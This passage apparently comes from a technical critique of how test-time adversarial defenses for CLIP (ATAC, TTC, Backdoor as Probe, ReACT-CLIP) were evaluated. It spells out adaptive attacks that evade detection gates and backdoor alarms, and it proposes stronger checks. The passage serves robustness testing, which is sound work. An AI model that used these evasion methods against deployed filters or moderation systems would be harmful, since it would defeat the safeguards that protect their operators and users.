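They conclude that ATAC has "nontrivial robustness" even in the worst case, but their attack was far from the worst case. It took ten steps, as many as the ordinary attack, although its gradient is harder to follow. They report results for only one weight on the gate term. Every accuracy under the adaptive attacks is a multiple of 1/240, so they seem to have used only 240 images per dataset. More steps, several random starts or a better loss could only lower the 7.7% accuracy.

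The comparison with TTC is also uneven. For the adaptive test, the ATAC paper lists a TTC counterattack budget of 2/255, half of what it used against PGD, so part of TTC's drop in accuracy may come from the weaker setting. The paper also counts it as a benefit that attacking ATAC takes longer, at 0.65 seconds per image instead of 0.15, but an attacker can still prepare a thousand images in about eleven minutes.

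### Defenses that rely on one measurement

ATAC's gate resembles those of other test-time defenses for CLIP. Each computes a number $s(x)$ from the image and corrects the prediction only if that number passes a threshold. If $f$ is plain CLIP and $c$ is CLIP with the correction, the defended classifier is

$$h(x)=\begin{cases}f(x) & \text{if } s(x)<\tau^*,\\ c(x) & \text{if } s(x)\ge\tau^*.\end{cases}$$

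An image is robust only if no perturbation within the budget gets a wrong answer from either branch. For nearly every image, plain CLIP misclassifies some perturbations within the budget, so the defense works only if $s$ is above the threshold for all of them. Developers usually check this at the points where PGD stops. Su and Balogh report that their measure separates clean images from PGD images almost perfectly, but PGD does not search for misclassified images with a low $\tau$.

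*You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect* (ICML 2026) examines six recent test-time defenses and finds that their robustness was substantially overestimated, because all of them fail under basic adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defense in mind. Each defense measures something that supposedly differs between clean and attacked images, and uses it to decide whether to keep or change CLIP's prediction. The paper's own attack, CLIP-MAD (Manipulating Assumed Difference), produces attacked images for which the assumed difference no longer holds. It avoids computing full gradients through the defense, and an attacker can combine it with existing attacks. In tests on 13 datasets, it markedly reduced the robustness of the defenses.

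A better measurement doesn't remove the weakness. Attacked images move more than clean ones under strong noise, and Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Beyond False Stability*, used this difference to gate TTC. This raised TTC's average of clean and attacked accuracy on eight fine-grained datasets from 65.7% to 71.4%. The difference appears with several kinds of noise and attack but largely vanishes in adversarially trained encoders.

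That last finding is a concern for defenders because it shows that a network can have successfully attacked images that react to noise much as clean ones do. An attack could test whether ordinary CLIP has such images too by searching for them with a loss term that penalizes movement under strong noise.

The same thing had happened to defenses for ordinary classifiers. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) found in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* that none of the defenses they examined significantly improved on models that stay fixed at test time, and that some weakened the underlying model.

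### How hard Backdoor as Probe was attacked

Wang and colleagues tested their defense, which plants a backdoor in CLIP's weights as an alarm for attacked images, against an attacker who knows about the alarm. If $p(x)$ is the alarm's response and 1.93 its threshold, the attacker maximizes

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f_{\theta'}(x'),y\big)-\beta\,\max\big(p(x')-1.93,\,0\big),$$

where CE is the cross-entropy loss, $f_{\theta'}$ is the edited encoder and $\beta$ sets how much weight staying below the alarm gets. They ran ten steps at 1/255 on ImageNet.

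| $\beta$ | Undefended CLIP | Backdoor as Probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 39.6% |
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 34.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 27.2% |
| 1 | 2.6% | 34.7% |

Accuracy under attack falls by about a third at the best setting. At $\beta=1$ the attacker sacrifices too much of the classification loss, so even plain CLIP classifies some images correctly.

This is a mild test, because the attack uses only the "avoid" strategy and its loss uses the encoder's output for the attacked image, not the corrected one. The attack therefore doesn't account for the three correction steps. Against ATAC, the lure strategy left less than a third as much accuracy as the avoid strategy. There seems to be no technical obstacle to using the lure strategy against Backdoor as Probe. An attacker can recompute the correction at every attack step and treat it as a constant when taking the gradient, and a similar approach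 brought TTC's accuracy close to zero.

The four settings of $\beta$ are also ten times apart, so a value between 0.1 and 1 might have made the attack stronger. An image should count as robust only if it survives all four attacks, but the table lists results for each setting separately. The combined figure is at most 27.2% and probably lower, because different images are likely to survive at different settings. The defense may still help, since undefended CLIP keeps only 0.3% under the same attack.

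### Attackers who know CLIP but not the defense

In the ReACT-CLIP paper, Malik and colleagues defend the usual way of testing by arguing that anyone can download CLIP, but an attacker won't know what correction a particular user has added to it. This is realistic for some attacks. Someone who posts altered pictures on the web to confuse whatever system reads them has no particular defense in mind, and a company can keep its own defense secret.

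The argument has to cover every attacker who doesn't know about the defense, but the tests mostly use one kind, who pushes the image as far from its true label as the budget allows. Su and Balogh's targeted and early-stopped attacks need no knowledge of ATAC. The targeted attack cuts its accuracy from 81.4% to 35.4%, and the early-stopped attack cuts it to 54.1%. Many real attackers would also choose a targeted attack, since they usually want a particular wrong answer. Other defenses are also sensitive to the type of attack. At 4/255, Backdoor as Probe was about half as accurate under targeted Auto-PGD as under plain PGD.

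Secrecy is also hard to keep when the defenses are published. The code for ReACT-CLIP is public. ATAC consists of five known transformations and two constants, and an attacker who suspected a defense of this type could optimize the perturbation to survive flips, rotations and noise. Researchers could test whether such attacks transfer by computing the adaptive attack against one defense and measuring how well it works on the others. If it transferred, an attacker would need to know only that the model had some defense, not which one.

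Results against attackers who don't know about the defense are therefore useful for estimating how well it resists untargeted attacks computed in advance on public CLIP. They are of little use for predicting how well it would protect a spam filter or moderation system that people have a reason to study and can test repeatedly.

### Checks on a reported robust accuracy

Some checks need only the numbers a paper reports. Accuracy under attack can't exceed clean accuracy when the unaltered image is one of the attacker's options. It also can't rise with the perturbation budget, though CSR's reported accuracy did. ATAC's reported average over 13 datasets rises from 60.0% at 1/255 to 80.9% at 4/255, so its true accuracy at the larger budget is at most 60.0%.

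ReACT-CLIP passes the first check but fails the second. Over nine datasets under 100 steps of PGD, it scored 59.0% at 1/255 and 64.3% at 16/255. Malik and colleagues attribute the lower score at 1/255 to weak attacks that the defense fails to detect. That explanation is reasonable, but it also means that an attacker with a budget of 16/255 would have done better with a smaller perturbation.

Another check is to run the attack at an extreme budget. At 127.5/255, an attacker can turn every pixel of any image the same middle gray. The classifier must then give all images the same label, so its accuracy can't exceed the share of the most common class, which is about 10% on CIFAR-10. Su and Balogh ran PGD at this budget to see how ATAC reacts to a very strong push away from the true label, and ATAC scored 98.25% on CIFAR-10. PGD did worse than replacing every image with plain gray would have,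 so it missed perturbations that certainly exist.

The remaining checks require new attacks:

- The attack should pass through the whole system, with a smooth stand-in for any hard threshold and an average over any randomness. It should try both to trigger the correction and to avoid it.
- Evaluators should run targeted, label-free and early-stopped versions as well, and score them together as AutoAttack does.
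- The number of steps and random starts should increase until accuracy stops falling. Ten steps are enough for plain CLIP, but nothing suggests that they are enough for a system with a gate and several correction steps.
- An attack that uses no gradients should also target the complete system. If it does better than the gradient attack, the defense is probably hiding its gradients from the attacker.

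A test-time defense that survives an adaptive attack must also be worth using instead of a fine-tuned encoder. In Su and Balogh's experiments, CLIP adversarially fine-tuned by the method of *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning* averaged 7.6% under PGD at 4/255 on the six datasets of the adaptive test, about the same as ATAC's 7.7% under the lure attack. On clean images, the fine-tuned encoder averaged 34.1% and ATAC averaged 57.3%. These results favor ATAC, but the fine-tuned encoder has no gate or correction to complicate the gradient, so ten-step PGD probably measures its robustness more accurately than the lure attack measures ATAC's.
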